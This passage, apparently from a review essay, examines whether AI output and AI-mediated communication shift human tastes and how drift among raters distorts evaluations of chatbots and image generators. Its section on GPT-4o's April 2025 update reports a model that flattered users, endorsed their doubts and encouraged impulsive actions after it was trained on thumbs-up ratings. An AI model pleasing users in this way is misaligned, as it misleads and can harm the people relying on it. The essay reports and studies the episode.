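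In this example, no rater made a mistake and nobody's taste changed. The information was missing because the Bradley-Terry formula scores each answer given only its prompt, and has no term for what the reader has already read. Asking raters to judge whole papers would reveal repetition within a paper, but their ratings still wouldn't reflect the irritation of a reviewer who meets the same phrase in the tenth paper of the week.

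Zamaraeva and colleagues offer this account as a conjecture, and one of their own tests counts against the simplest version of it. They had an open model, Tülu 3, write papers at three stages of its training, and it used "rather than" no more often after learning from preferences than before. Companies such as OpenAI don't publish their preference data, so outsiders can't run the same test on the models that overuse the phrase most. The raters' and annoyed readers' judgments may also differ because the raters were judging answers to everyday requests, where a careful contrast can seem helpful, while the readers were judging scientific prose.

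Instructions may also contribute. In one of the collections, researchers randomly assigned models instructions to be honest, helpful or something else. The instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15 percent compared with the instruction to be helpful. Models may have learned that an easy way to sound honest is to mention a claim and decline to make it. If so, banning the phrase might only change the habit's form. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers, it used "rather than" less and the pattern "X, not Y" more.

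### Warmer messages and changed manners

Email and messaging programs often suggest short replies that a user can send with one tap. These suggestions tend to be cheerful. Wenker (2022) recounts in *Who Wrote this?* that early versions of Google's Smart Reply suggested "I love you" more than anything else, whether the message came from a sibling or a boss, and that Google then filtered out emotional statements.

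Suggested replies could change both how people write and what they consider polite. Suppose everyone in an office starts tapping "Thanks so much!" because it saves time. Their messages become warmer, but they may still find a plain "Thanks" polite. If they come to find it curt, their view of politeness has changed too. If courtesy depends on how people take a message, a colleague who never used the suggestions and still writes "Thanks" would then be less polite than before.

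The experiments mostly concern the first kind of change. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 219 pairs of people discussed a policy question by text, with access to Google's suggested replies assigned at random. People who had the suggestions used them for about one message in seven. The more a partner used them, the more cooperative and friendly people rated that partner. But people gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using suggestions, and their suspicions matched actual use only weakly.

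In a second experiment, another 291 pairs received either Google's suggested messages, only positive ones, only negative ones or none. Conversations were more negative with the negative suggestions than with the positive ones or Google's. Google's suggestions did not make conversations detectably more positive than having none. When the researchers removed the suggested messages from the transcripts, the differences between the groups almost disappeared. The suggestions changed the conversations mainly because people sent them, and seeing them had little effect on what people wrote themselves.

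An earlier laboratory study by Hannah Mieczkowski and colleagues points the same way. Naaman, one of Hohenstein's co-authors, cites it in the slides *My AI must have been broken* as evidence of a shift toward positive language among 35 pairs who worked on a task with or without suggested replies. But Diamond (2024) reports in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* that although the suggestions were more positive than people's own language, this positivity did not carry over to the messages users wrote themselves.

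There is some evidence of a wider effect on tone. In their first experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues found that people wrote slightly more positive messages of their own when their partner used more suggestions. This could be ordinary reciprocity, since people tend to respond to friendly messages in kind. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2026), Huq, Claggett and Shirado had 711 people discuss divisive political topics in small groups. AI suggestions that took other members' views into account made the discussions more positive, even though many participants used few or none of them. It may be enough for a few people to adopt a friendlier tone.

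No participants in these experiments were asked whether their idea of a polite message had changed. Wenker notes that writers often tone down suggestions that are too positive, which indicates that they still have their own sense of how warm a message should be. Wenker also observes that nobody yet knows how much positive language is normal in a given situation, so there is no agreed baseline for measuring a change.

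Counting polite words would not show what people consider polite. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 study by Gohari Sadr and colleagues in which a standard measure classed 84.5 percent of a model's replies as polite, but only 41.7 percent were culturally correct. The way people talk to chatbots is no better a guide. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, users were blunt in 81.5 percent and polite in 5.6 percent, but someone who types bare commands to a chatbot may still think it rude to address a colleague that way.

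No study seems to have directly measured a change in people's view of politeness. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is the closest recent study. In it, 53 people rated moral scenarios, discussed some of them with a chatbot and rated them again. When the chatbot was told to push for a stricter or more lenient view, people's judgments moved in that direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Discussions with a neutral chatbot made no difference.

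This study was small, and persuasive effects rarely grow over two weeks, so the result needs to be replicated. The chatbot was also arguing for a view, which a suggested "Sounds great!" does not do. The same design could be used to test whether cheerful suggestions change manners. Researchers could randomly turn the suggestions on or off for a few months and have both groups rate the politeness of the same plain messages at the start and the end.

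### Flattery that people already liked

A chatbot can also win approval by giving people more of something they already enjoy. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

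One change trained the model partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that before the release some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but users in comparison trials liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

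The update could succeed in the trials without changing anyone's taste. People enjoyed praise and agreement long before chatbots, and the thumbs-up signal rewarded the model for providing them. The later complaints don't require a change of taste either. The same person may enjoy one compliment and resent the twentieth, as with the phrase "rather than", or the people who complained may not have been the ones who gave the thumbs-up.

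This makes the case different from the picture panel, where marks rose partly because the panel's tastes changed. Judging the new GPT-4o by users' tastes from before the update would not have exposed the problem if those tastes were measured by quick reactions to single answers, which were favorable. Users' considered opinion after a week of use would have been a better test. The conditions under which tastes are measured can therefore matter as much as the date.

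If the flattery had lasted for months, users might also have come to find an ordinary helpful answer cold, much as the office workers might come to find a plain "Thanks" curt. OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could find out.

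## Evidence from images and design

Like chatbots, image generators have recognizable habits, some of which they learn from people's ratings. Researchers have measured how those ratings narrow what generators make, and how working with AI makes different people's work more alike. Both findings concern output, and there is much weaker evidence that people now like a smaller range of things.

### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

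The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small model that predicts, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much people would like a picture. Christoph Schuhmann, the German high school teacher who founded the non-profit LAION, built it alone. LAION used it to select images for a training dataset, and Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on that dataset. Researchers also use the predictor to grade the pictures that generators make. It can therefore affect both what a generator learns from and how well the generator appears to perform.

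Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind the predictor to three collections.

| Collection | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
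| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 LAION volunteers | 1.5 |

In the two smaller collections, most images had only one rater, whose opinion became the score. Fifty volunteers supplied 87 percent of the ratings in the second collection. After looking at the results, Schuhmann used personal taste to decide how to combine the collections.

LAION had not released a newer predictor by January 2026. Anyone who uses the existing one today is still judging images by the tastes of hobby photographers before 2012 and AI enthusiasts in 2022.

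The predictor also learned only the average of each image's ratings. On the contest site, voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, and averaging hides this disagreement. A picture that every voter rates 7 passes the commonly used threshold of 6.5, while a picture that half the voters rate 10 and the other half rate 2 averages 6 and fails.

Only about 625,000 images in LAION's dataset met that threshold of 6.5, or about one in 1,900 of the roughly 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5. Images whose captions mentioned women passed more often than chance would predict, and those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often.

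Taylor and colleagues then used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, among them 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 30,011 images of Greek and Roman art reached that score, perhaps partly because the predictor gives low scores to photographs of three-dimensional objects.

A comparison among paintings is fairer. In a collection of 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39 percent of the works but 73 percent of those the predictor scored 6.5 or higher. It scored 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a painter of French city scenes, that high, but only one of 762 Picassos and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings.

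These scores may fairly summarize what the raters liked, but they become a problem when developers treat them as a measure of quality for everyone. The audit shows what the filter lets through, but not how much filtering changed the pictures that generators later made. The filter's influence on current generators is hard to judge because developers now disclose less about their training data.

### Asking for an unattractive picture

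The predictor filters images before a generator learns from them. Reward models act later and more directly, because developers train the generator itself to score well on them. *Position*, which warned that this training can end up fitting users to the generator, also reports tests of what happens when a user wants something that most people dislike.

The researchers had an AI model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to ask for features that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption. The same AI model, whose judgments agreed well with people's, then decided which picture in each pair better fitted the rewritten caption.

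One of the generators was DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev trained further toward high aesthetic scores. In about 64 percent of cases, the picture it made when asked for something unattractive fit that request no better than the picture it made when not asked.

The reward models had the same bias. HPSv3, a widely used one, scored both pictures against the request for an unattractive picture and gave the better-fitting one the higher score only 38 percent of the time. BLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text but not to predict preferences, chose correctly 96.5 percent of the time, so the requests were clear enough for a model to follow. HPSv3's developers had trained it only on pairs of pictures about which raters strongly agreed, so it had little chance to learn about minority tastes.

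HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI pictures can score 10 to 15. It also usually scored happy faces higher than angry ones, even when the prompt specified an angry face.

Training on preferences need not have this result. Google's generator Nano Banana followed the requests for unattractive pictures well and still made conventionally attractive ones when asked. Flux Krea, whose developers tuned it to their own taste and tried to avoid an "AI look", did better than the other Flux models.

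Someone who asks for a harsh, badly lit picture and gets a pretty one can fairly complain that the system put other people's approval ahead of theirs. It doesn't follow that such users will come to want pretty pictures. *Position* argues that they are under pressure to change their tastes in this way, which it calls "reversed alignment", but its experiments test generators and reward models and don't measure any change in users.

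### How much more alike the output is

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) examines what image generators produce when nobody guides them. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a sentence. Another model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the generator made the next picture from that description. The researchers ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each, using 100 starting sentences and seven settings for how random the descriptions were.

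One loop began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents before a military action. It ended with a luxurious red room and no people. To measure such changes, the researchers converted each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the distance between two lists *u* and *v* as

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

By the end, descriptions were at a distance of about 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting points, on a scale where identical descriptions are at 0 and unrelated ones are at about 1. The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, with motifs such as lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial rooms. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music".

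A distance of 0.85 shows only that the loops ended far from where they began, and they could still have ended in 700 different places. The grouping is evidence that they didn't, but the number 12 is uncertain. The method sorts any set of descriptions into some number of groups, and it found 15 to 20 when the researchers analysed each setting separately. They had also chosen starting sentences that were as different from one another as possible, so many processes would have made them more alike. The average distance between starting sentences was 0.90, and comparing this with the average distance between final descriptions would show the narrowing more directly.

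The describing model may contribute more to the changes in content than the image generator does. When the researchers tried 16 combinations of four generators and four describing models, the choice of describing model explained about 14 percent of the variation in how much the content changed from round to round, while the choice of generator explained 0.2 percent. Hintze and colleagues point out that people who pass stories or drawings along a chain also lose unusual details.

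Elgammal (2026), in *‘Visual elevator music’*, grants that hardly anyone uses AI this way, but treats the loop as a diagnostic tool for finding what the systems preserve when no one intervenes, which seems reasonable. Elgammal also concludes that cultural stagnation is already happening, which goes well beyond what an experiment with no retraining and no human viewers can show.

Newer generators can be repetitive as well. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) shows three pictures that GPT-Image-2 made for "marriage" and three for "freedom". Rings and hearts recur in the marriage pictures, and open arms or released birds recur in the freedom pictures. Other generators depicted the same ideas differently. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that people see more variety from several generators than from one.

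Most people who create with AI also contribute ideas of their own. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared work made with and without generative AI. The peer-reviewed version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as *d* = 0.334, where

$$d = \frac{\text{average similarity with AI} - \text{average similarity without AI}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

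Suppose each piece of work gets a score for how much it resembles other people's, and the scores with and without AI follow bell curves of equal width. A random piece made with AI would then score higher than a random piece made without it about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI made no difference.

Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the loss of variety was greatest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and smaller in more open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A few studies compared published essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common and also found a small loss of variety. Most of the research concerns text, so the average effect may not apply to pictures.

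In some of the studies, people's work still tended to be more alike when they later did a new task without AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer consider this evidence preliminary. They compare the general effect to fixation, in which seeing examples limits the ideas people have afterward. Even a lasting effect on what people make would not show that their tastes had changed.

There is a plausible account of how AI-generated websites could become more alike, but no comparable measurement. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 academic and informal sources and tried six vibe coding tools. In vibe coding, a person describes a website in ordinary language and an AI model writes the code. A request for "a playful website" doesn't specify the layout, colours or components, so the model uses its defaults. The user then sees a finished page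 and has little reason to start again.

In one example from Shin and colleagues, models gave a Japanese website a minimalist layout and justified this as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to favour dense information. The researchers suggest that tools should ask about such choices and offer alternatives before building the page. Their study identifies risks but doesn't estimate how much more alike AI-built websites are than others.

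### Between output and taste

Narrower AI output can narrow people's taste only if they see enough of it and seeing it changes what they like. The studies of loops and creative work measure the output but not how much of it each person sees, and that amount makes a large difference. Suppose 80 percent of AI pictures are glossy, compared with 40 percent of other pictures. If one in ten of the pictures a person sees comes from AI, the glossy share of the pictures they see rises from 40 to 44 percent. If half come from AI, it rises to 60 percent.

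The last link, from seeing to liking, is inferred from experiments such as those on paintings in lectures and on AI faces beside job applicants. They show that exposure can shift some judgments, but not that the public's taste has narrowed. The lock-in theorem isn't evidence of that either, because its model assumes that taste follows output. Researchers have data on how people respond to AI art at one time, but not on how those responses change as AI pictures spread.

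### The AI Art Turing Test

In autumn 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 made with AI, and asked readers to tell them apart. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median score was 60 percent, a little better than guessing. Among the 9,152 who named a favourite and had judged whether it was made by a human or with AI, 55.6 percent had chosen an AI picture. Choosing at random would have given about 52 percent.

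People tended to believe that a human had made their favourite. They said so 76.6 percent of the time, whereas other people said so of the same pictures 54.6 percent of the time. Some people say "human" more often than others, and some pictures look more human to everyone, so the researchers fitted the equation

$$h_{ij} = \beta f_{ij} + \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here *h* is 1 if person *i* judged picture *j* to be human-made and 0 otherwise, and *f* is 1 if the picture was that person's favourite and 0 otherwise. The terms *α* and *γ* adjust for differences between people and between pictures, and *ε* is the unexplained variation. The estimate of *β* was 22.1 percentage points, and it was nearly the same whether the favourite was made by AI or by a human.

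Respondents also rated their opinion of AI art from 1, the most negative, to 5, the most positive.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite was an AI picture | 47% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Believed their AI favourite was human-made | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| Other people who thought those AI favourites were human-made | 54% | 52% | 47% | 43% | 38% |

People who disliked AI art in general could still like particular examples. Even among those with the lowest opinion of it, nearly half chose an AI picture, and most of those who did believed that a person had made it.

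The results are weak evidence that people like a typical machine style. People who make AI art submitted the AI pictures, and the organizer removed any with obvious defects. The respondents were readers of one blog, and the test had no earlier round for comparison. Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, ask what a shift in preference toward synthetic art would mean for society. To detect such a shift, researchers would need to show the same pictures to similar people later.

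It is also unclear whether liking a picture leads people to believe that a human made it, or the reverse. Respondents named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they may have picked from those they had already called human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before saying who wrote them. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to attribute it to a human. The order of the questions can't explain this result, but readers could have suspected who the author was before they rated the poem.

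### How a label could turn people against a style

People tend to like a picture less when experimenters tell them that AI made it. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled experiments and found a small negative effect on emotional response and liking across 94 results from 27 studies. The effect was moderate on how people interpreted a work and judged its meaning, and small on how they perceived basic features such as colour, though only six studies had measured perception of these features. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people, in which the same work seemed less creative when labelled as AI-made and so inspired less awe.

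This is a response to information about who made a picture, and on its own it needn't involve a change in taste. It could lead to one if people learn to associate a certain look with AI. They might first rate glossy pictures lower because they suspect a machine made them, and after enough repetition come to dislike gloss wherever they find it.

Familiarity and suspicion would then pull in opposite directions. Suppose seeing a lot of gloss raises people's liking for it by 0.3 points, while believing that AI made a picture lowers their rating by 0.6. If viewers take a glossy picture for AI work with probability *s*, the average change in its rating is

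$$0.3 - 0.6s.$$

Gloss gains 0.18 points when *s* is 0.2, gains nothing at 0.5, and loses 0.18 at 0.8. As people become familiar with a style through exposure, they also learn to recognize it as a machine's, and a narrow style is easier to recognize than a varied one. Homogenized output could therefore shift people's tastes away from its own style.

To test whether AI art has turned people against a glossy look, researchers could show them glossy photographs that they know are from 1995. If people who have seen a lot of AI art come to like those photographs less, while similar people who have seen little do not, the first group has probably turned against the look itself. Ratings of new pictures could not show this, because viewers might like gloss as much as ever and merely suspect that every glossy picture was made by AI.

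The AI Art Turing Test provides slight evidence of such avoidance. When the people most negative about AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite, it was usually one that also looked human-made to others (last row of the table). But they gave their opinion of AI art after choosing, and the pictures differed in many ways besides how artificial they looked.

The bias against AI labels may not last. It was weaker among younger people, which could mean that it will fade or that people become less tolerant as they age, and the pooled studies can't separate the two possibilities. Interviewed in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive color and brightness* (Dolan, 2026), de Rooij compares the bias to early resistance to photography and suggests that it may be transitional. The bias also varied with how the studies were run. It was stronger in online studies than elsewhere,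 and many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, which may have provoked more hostility than presenting it as a tool used by a person would have.

### A comparison from fashion

People and institutions can keep a visual standard narrow without AI. *Cultural evolution of beauty standards* (Boucherie, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 793,199 records of fashion models' work in advertisements, magazines and runway shows over 25 years. Its preprint, *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025), reports that the average height, waist and hips of female models hardly changed between 2000 and 2024. Their estimated body fat stayed about 20 percentage points below that of young women in the United States.

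The spread of models' measurements roughly doubled. For hips, the standard deviation rose from 2 to 4 centimetres. Most of the change came from plus-size models, whose share rose from almost zero to about 1 percent. The middle half of models remained as similar to one another as before.

A few models can greatly increase the standard deviation because it gives extremes great weight. Suppose the hip measurements of 99 percent of models have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the other 1 percent have hips 35 centimetres larger. The standard deviation for the whole group is then about 4 centimetres, but the average rises by only 0.35 centimetres and the typical model looks the same. A single score for variety could mislead a study of AI pictures in the same way, since a few very strange pictures could raise the score while the typical picture stayed the same.

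Other parts of the standard did change. The share of non-White models rose from 13 percent in 2011 to 44 percent in 2024. Rules may also have had some effect. In 2006, Milan's fashion week banned female models with a body mass index (weight relative to height) below 18.5. Models' average estimated body fat rose there by about 0.5 percentage points relative to other fashion capitals, and by more among the thinnest models. A 2017 French law that required a medical certificate but set no numerical limit had no detectable effect. The preprint concludes that numerical limits work better, while the published version says only that they may, which is more appropriate because the two rules come from different countries and decades.

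Changes in casting can also be short-lived. The Star's *Body inclusivity fades as fashion runways return to a thinner ideal* (2025) reports that 97.1 percent of 9,038 runway looks for Spring/Summer 2026 were worn by very small models.

All these figures describe whom designers and editors chose to show, so any effect on the public's taste is an inference, as it is with AI pictures. The Milan rule would have been a good opportunity to test for that effect, because it changed what audiences saw whether or not their taste had changed. Researchers could have asked followers of the Milan shows and followers of shows elsewhere to rate the same photographs before the rule and again a few years after it.

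## Measuring drift in the people who rate AI output

If the average mark from a panel of picture raters goes up, taste is only one of five things that may have changed. The pictures may be different. The company may have replaced some strict raters with generous ones. The raters may be using the scale differently, giving a 4 to what they used to give a 3. The prompts may be easier, with more sunsets and fewer crowded streets. Or the raters may have come to like different things. The average can't show which of these happened, and several can happen at once.

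The meaning of a rating scale can change a lot. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply over time without a matching rise in quality. But in their own data on chatbot votes, they found that people had become harder to please.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a comparison site since renamed Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous chatbots side by side, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote.

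Many of the models on the site never changed, because their developers had published them as fixed, dated versions or released a single set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Chen and colleagues analysed the 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024 in which both models were fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1 percent.

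Most pairs were on the site together for only a few months, so the long trend comes from many overlapping pairs. But fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, and their combined share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent.

Across all the site's votes, including those on new models, the share hardly changed, going from 19.4 percent in the first month to 20.6 percent in the last. Meanwhile the models improved so much that one from August 2024 would score about 78 percent on average against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Voters' demands seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

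The researchers repeated the analysis in many ways to find out whether the voters had really changed.

| Votes compared, all on unchanged pairs | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
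| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |

A change in the mix of voters can't explain the second and third rows, because those rows compare voters with themselves. But the site identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people in one home or office. Each month's newcomers were also harsher than the previous month's, though the site had no earlier votes from them. They may have come to expect more after using AI elsewhere, or later arrivals may have been more demanding people to begin with.

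The weakest point in this evidence is that the questions may have changed. The public records contain no text, so nobody can check whether people asked harder questions in 2024. Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject, length and seven difficulty labels, which lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. Differences that the labels miss could still explain some of the remaining rise.

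Arena voters weren't harsher just after seeing a strong model. Similarly, in the hiring experiment with AI-generated faces, the drop in ratings wasn't largest right after an AI face. A slowly rising standard fits the Arena votes better than a contrast between consecutive answers.

### A higher bar and a different taste

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple threshold model. Let *q* be the quality of each answer as the voter perceives it, and *r* the lowest quality the voter will accept. Then

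$$\text{the vote is "both are bad"} \iff \max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

Suppose a voter perceives one answer as a 6 and the other as a 5. With a threshold of 5.5, the voter picks the first. If the threshold rises to 6.5, the voter rejects both but still thinks the first is better. A change in taste could instead reverse the order. If the first answer is chatty and the second terse, a voter who comes to prefer terse answers might perceive them as a 5 and a 6, and pick the second.

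Rejections can also rise because voters look more closely. If the voter notices a flaw in each answer, the perceived qualities might fall to 5 and 4, both below even the old threshold of 5.5. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it's impossible to tell from the votes whether voters are looking more closely or have raised their threshold. The difference matters for the philosophical question because Hume would count noticing more as an improvement in the judge, whereas someone can demand more without noticing anything new.

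The models' ranking was stable in 2024. Among votes that favored one answer, the stronger model's share showed no trend that year, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The ranking was less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points during the first months. There were few votes in that period, and they covered a small set of early models.

Even the stable period doesn't show that taste stayed the same. The stronger model's share is an average over many pairs, and changes in different pairs may have cancelled out. If strong and weak models were equally terse, voters could have come to prefer terse answers without changing this average. Many of the questions also concerned code or mathematics, where taste has little to do with the right answer.

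When raters give marks, a change in their taste could be hidden if they also become stricter. If a year of looking at glossy pictures makes them like such pictures 0.4 points more, but they also become 0.4 points stricter with all pictures, their marks for old glossy pictures will stay the same. Their choices between glossy and matte pictures would show the change.

### Correcting one model with the others

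Chen and colleagues also tested whether unchanged models can serve as references for one another. They took the 18 unchanged models with the most votes over at least four months. For 17 of them, "both are bad" votes became significantly more common, so anyone who tracked these models one at a time would have concluded that nearly all of them had got worse.

For each model, the researchers then estimated how much harsher votes were each month, using only pairs that did not include that model. When they subtracted these estimates from the votes on pairs that did include it, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

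The correction works because the drift was much the same for every model. It removes anything that affects all the models equally, which could include harder questions as well as stricter voters. It would not remove a growing taste for one style, because that would help some models and hurt others. References for measuring taste therefore need to cover several styles, and researchers should report results for each style separately.

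### Asking the same people again

In smaller studies, people judge the same thing twice. Researchers can control more details than they could on a public website, but the results are harder to separate from noise.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round included six ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, though participants didn't know that an idea would be repeated. They rated it 0.44 points higher the second time on a scale from 0 to 10.

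That rise could easily be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual ratings were also noisy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that it had really changed. The study shows that researchers' ratings vary, but it is weak evidence for the drift in its title.

Between the rounds, the team adjusted its AI system to match the first set of ratings. The system's new selection of ideas scored 0.29 points higher than its first. Subtracting the 0.44 points that the unchanged idea had gained leaves a corrected change of about −0.16. The team concludes that the apparent improvement disappeared once it allowed for drift. But the confidence interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the system may have improved a little, got worse or stayed the same.

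On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas in the second round had also been in the first. The team could have estimated the drift more precisely by using these repeats as references, along with the published idea.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports a retest after a much longer gap. One leader from each of three organizations of disabled people rated how well AI-generated images represented their community, and one of these raters scored some of the images again six months later. The weighted kappa between the two sets of scores was 0.54. Weighted kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, and it counts large disagreements more than small ones.

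Most of the disagreements were by one point on a five-point scale. In the examples the researchers examined, the rater had often lowered a mark after noticing something wrong, such as a blindfold on a blind person or a cane in the wrong setting. They conclude that the rater had become more observant. Closer scrutiny is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is a few examples from one person.

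Some ratings may not express a preference at all. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. It found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, with gaps of up to 90 points. One person gave a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100.

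The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the person probably had no opinion to report. In 14 others, they thought people had formed a view on the spot and might reasonably have formed a different one. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind. The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so they don't show how common each kind of rating is in general.

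The scores of 10, 50 and 100 that one person gave the greeting are noise, not two changes of taste. With enough raters, such noise mostly averages out, but it can still look like drift if researchers choose their references badly. Suppose they pick the pictures that scored highest in January. Some of those pictures scored high partly by luck, and their scores will tend to fall in December even if everyone's taste is the same. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the references before anyone has rated them. They can also measure the noise with an early retest, as Abe and colleagues did when they had people rate photographs again after more than two weeks.

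### When a new rater joins

Companies often replace or add raters, and a strict new rater can make a system seem worse. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI system that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored part of every batch. A second joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on.

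The average score of batch *t* is

$$\bar y_t = \theta_t + \sum_r s_{rt}\,\gamma_r + \bar\varepsilon_t,$$

where *θ* (theta) is how well the system is working, *s* is the share of the batch that reviewer *r* scored, *γ* (gamma) is how generous that reviewer is, and *ε* is noise. On the same batches, the two reviewers' scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and the newcomer was the stricter one. When such a reviewer takes over half of a batch, the average falls by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the system hasn't changed.

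The raw scores flattened after the second reviewer joined. Because both reviewers had scored the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could estimate and remove the difference between the reviewers. The adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

This method assumes that no reviewer gets easier or harder interviews than the others within a batch, and that each reviewer's generosity stays constant. The second assumption rules out the drift that a study of taste would look for. If both reviewers had grown stricter together, the adjusted scores would have made the system look worse than it was. Zhang and Esposito had some independent evidence, since support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. A picture panel has no equivalent of support tickets, so it depends more on works that stay the same.

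### Whether bold type should count

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government where people compare chatbots' answers. They added features of style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta f\Big)$$

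Each *β* is a model's appeal apart from the measured features. For each feature *f*, such as the amount of bold type, *Δf* is the difference between the two answers, measured in standard deviations, and *γ* is now the weight voters give to that feature.

An answer's odds of winning were 19 percent higher for each standard deviation of extra bold type, after adjusting for other formatting and for which model wrote the answer. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced the figure to 11 percent. At that rate, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its opponent would win about 53 percent of otherwise even matches. A more varied vocabulary had a slightly stronger association with winning.

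Removing the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. On the site's own leaderboard in July 2026, adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

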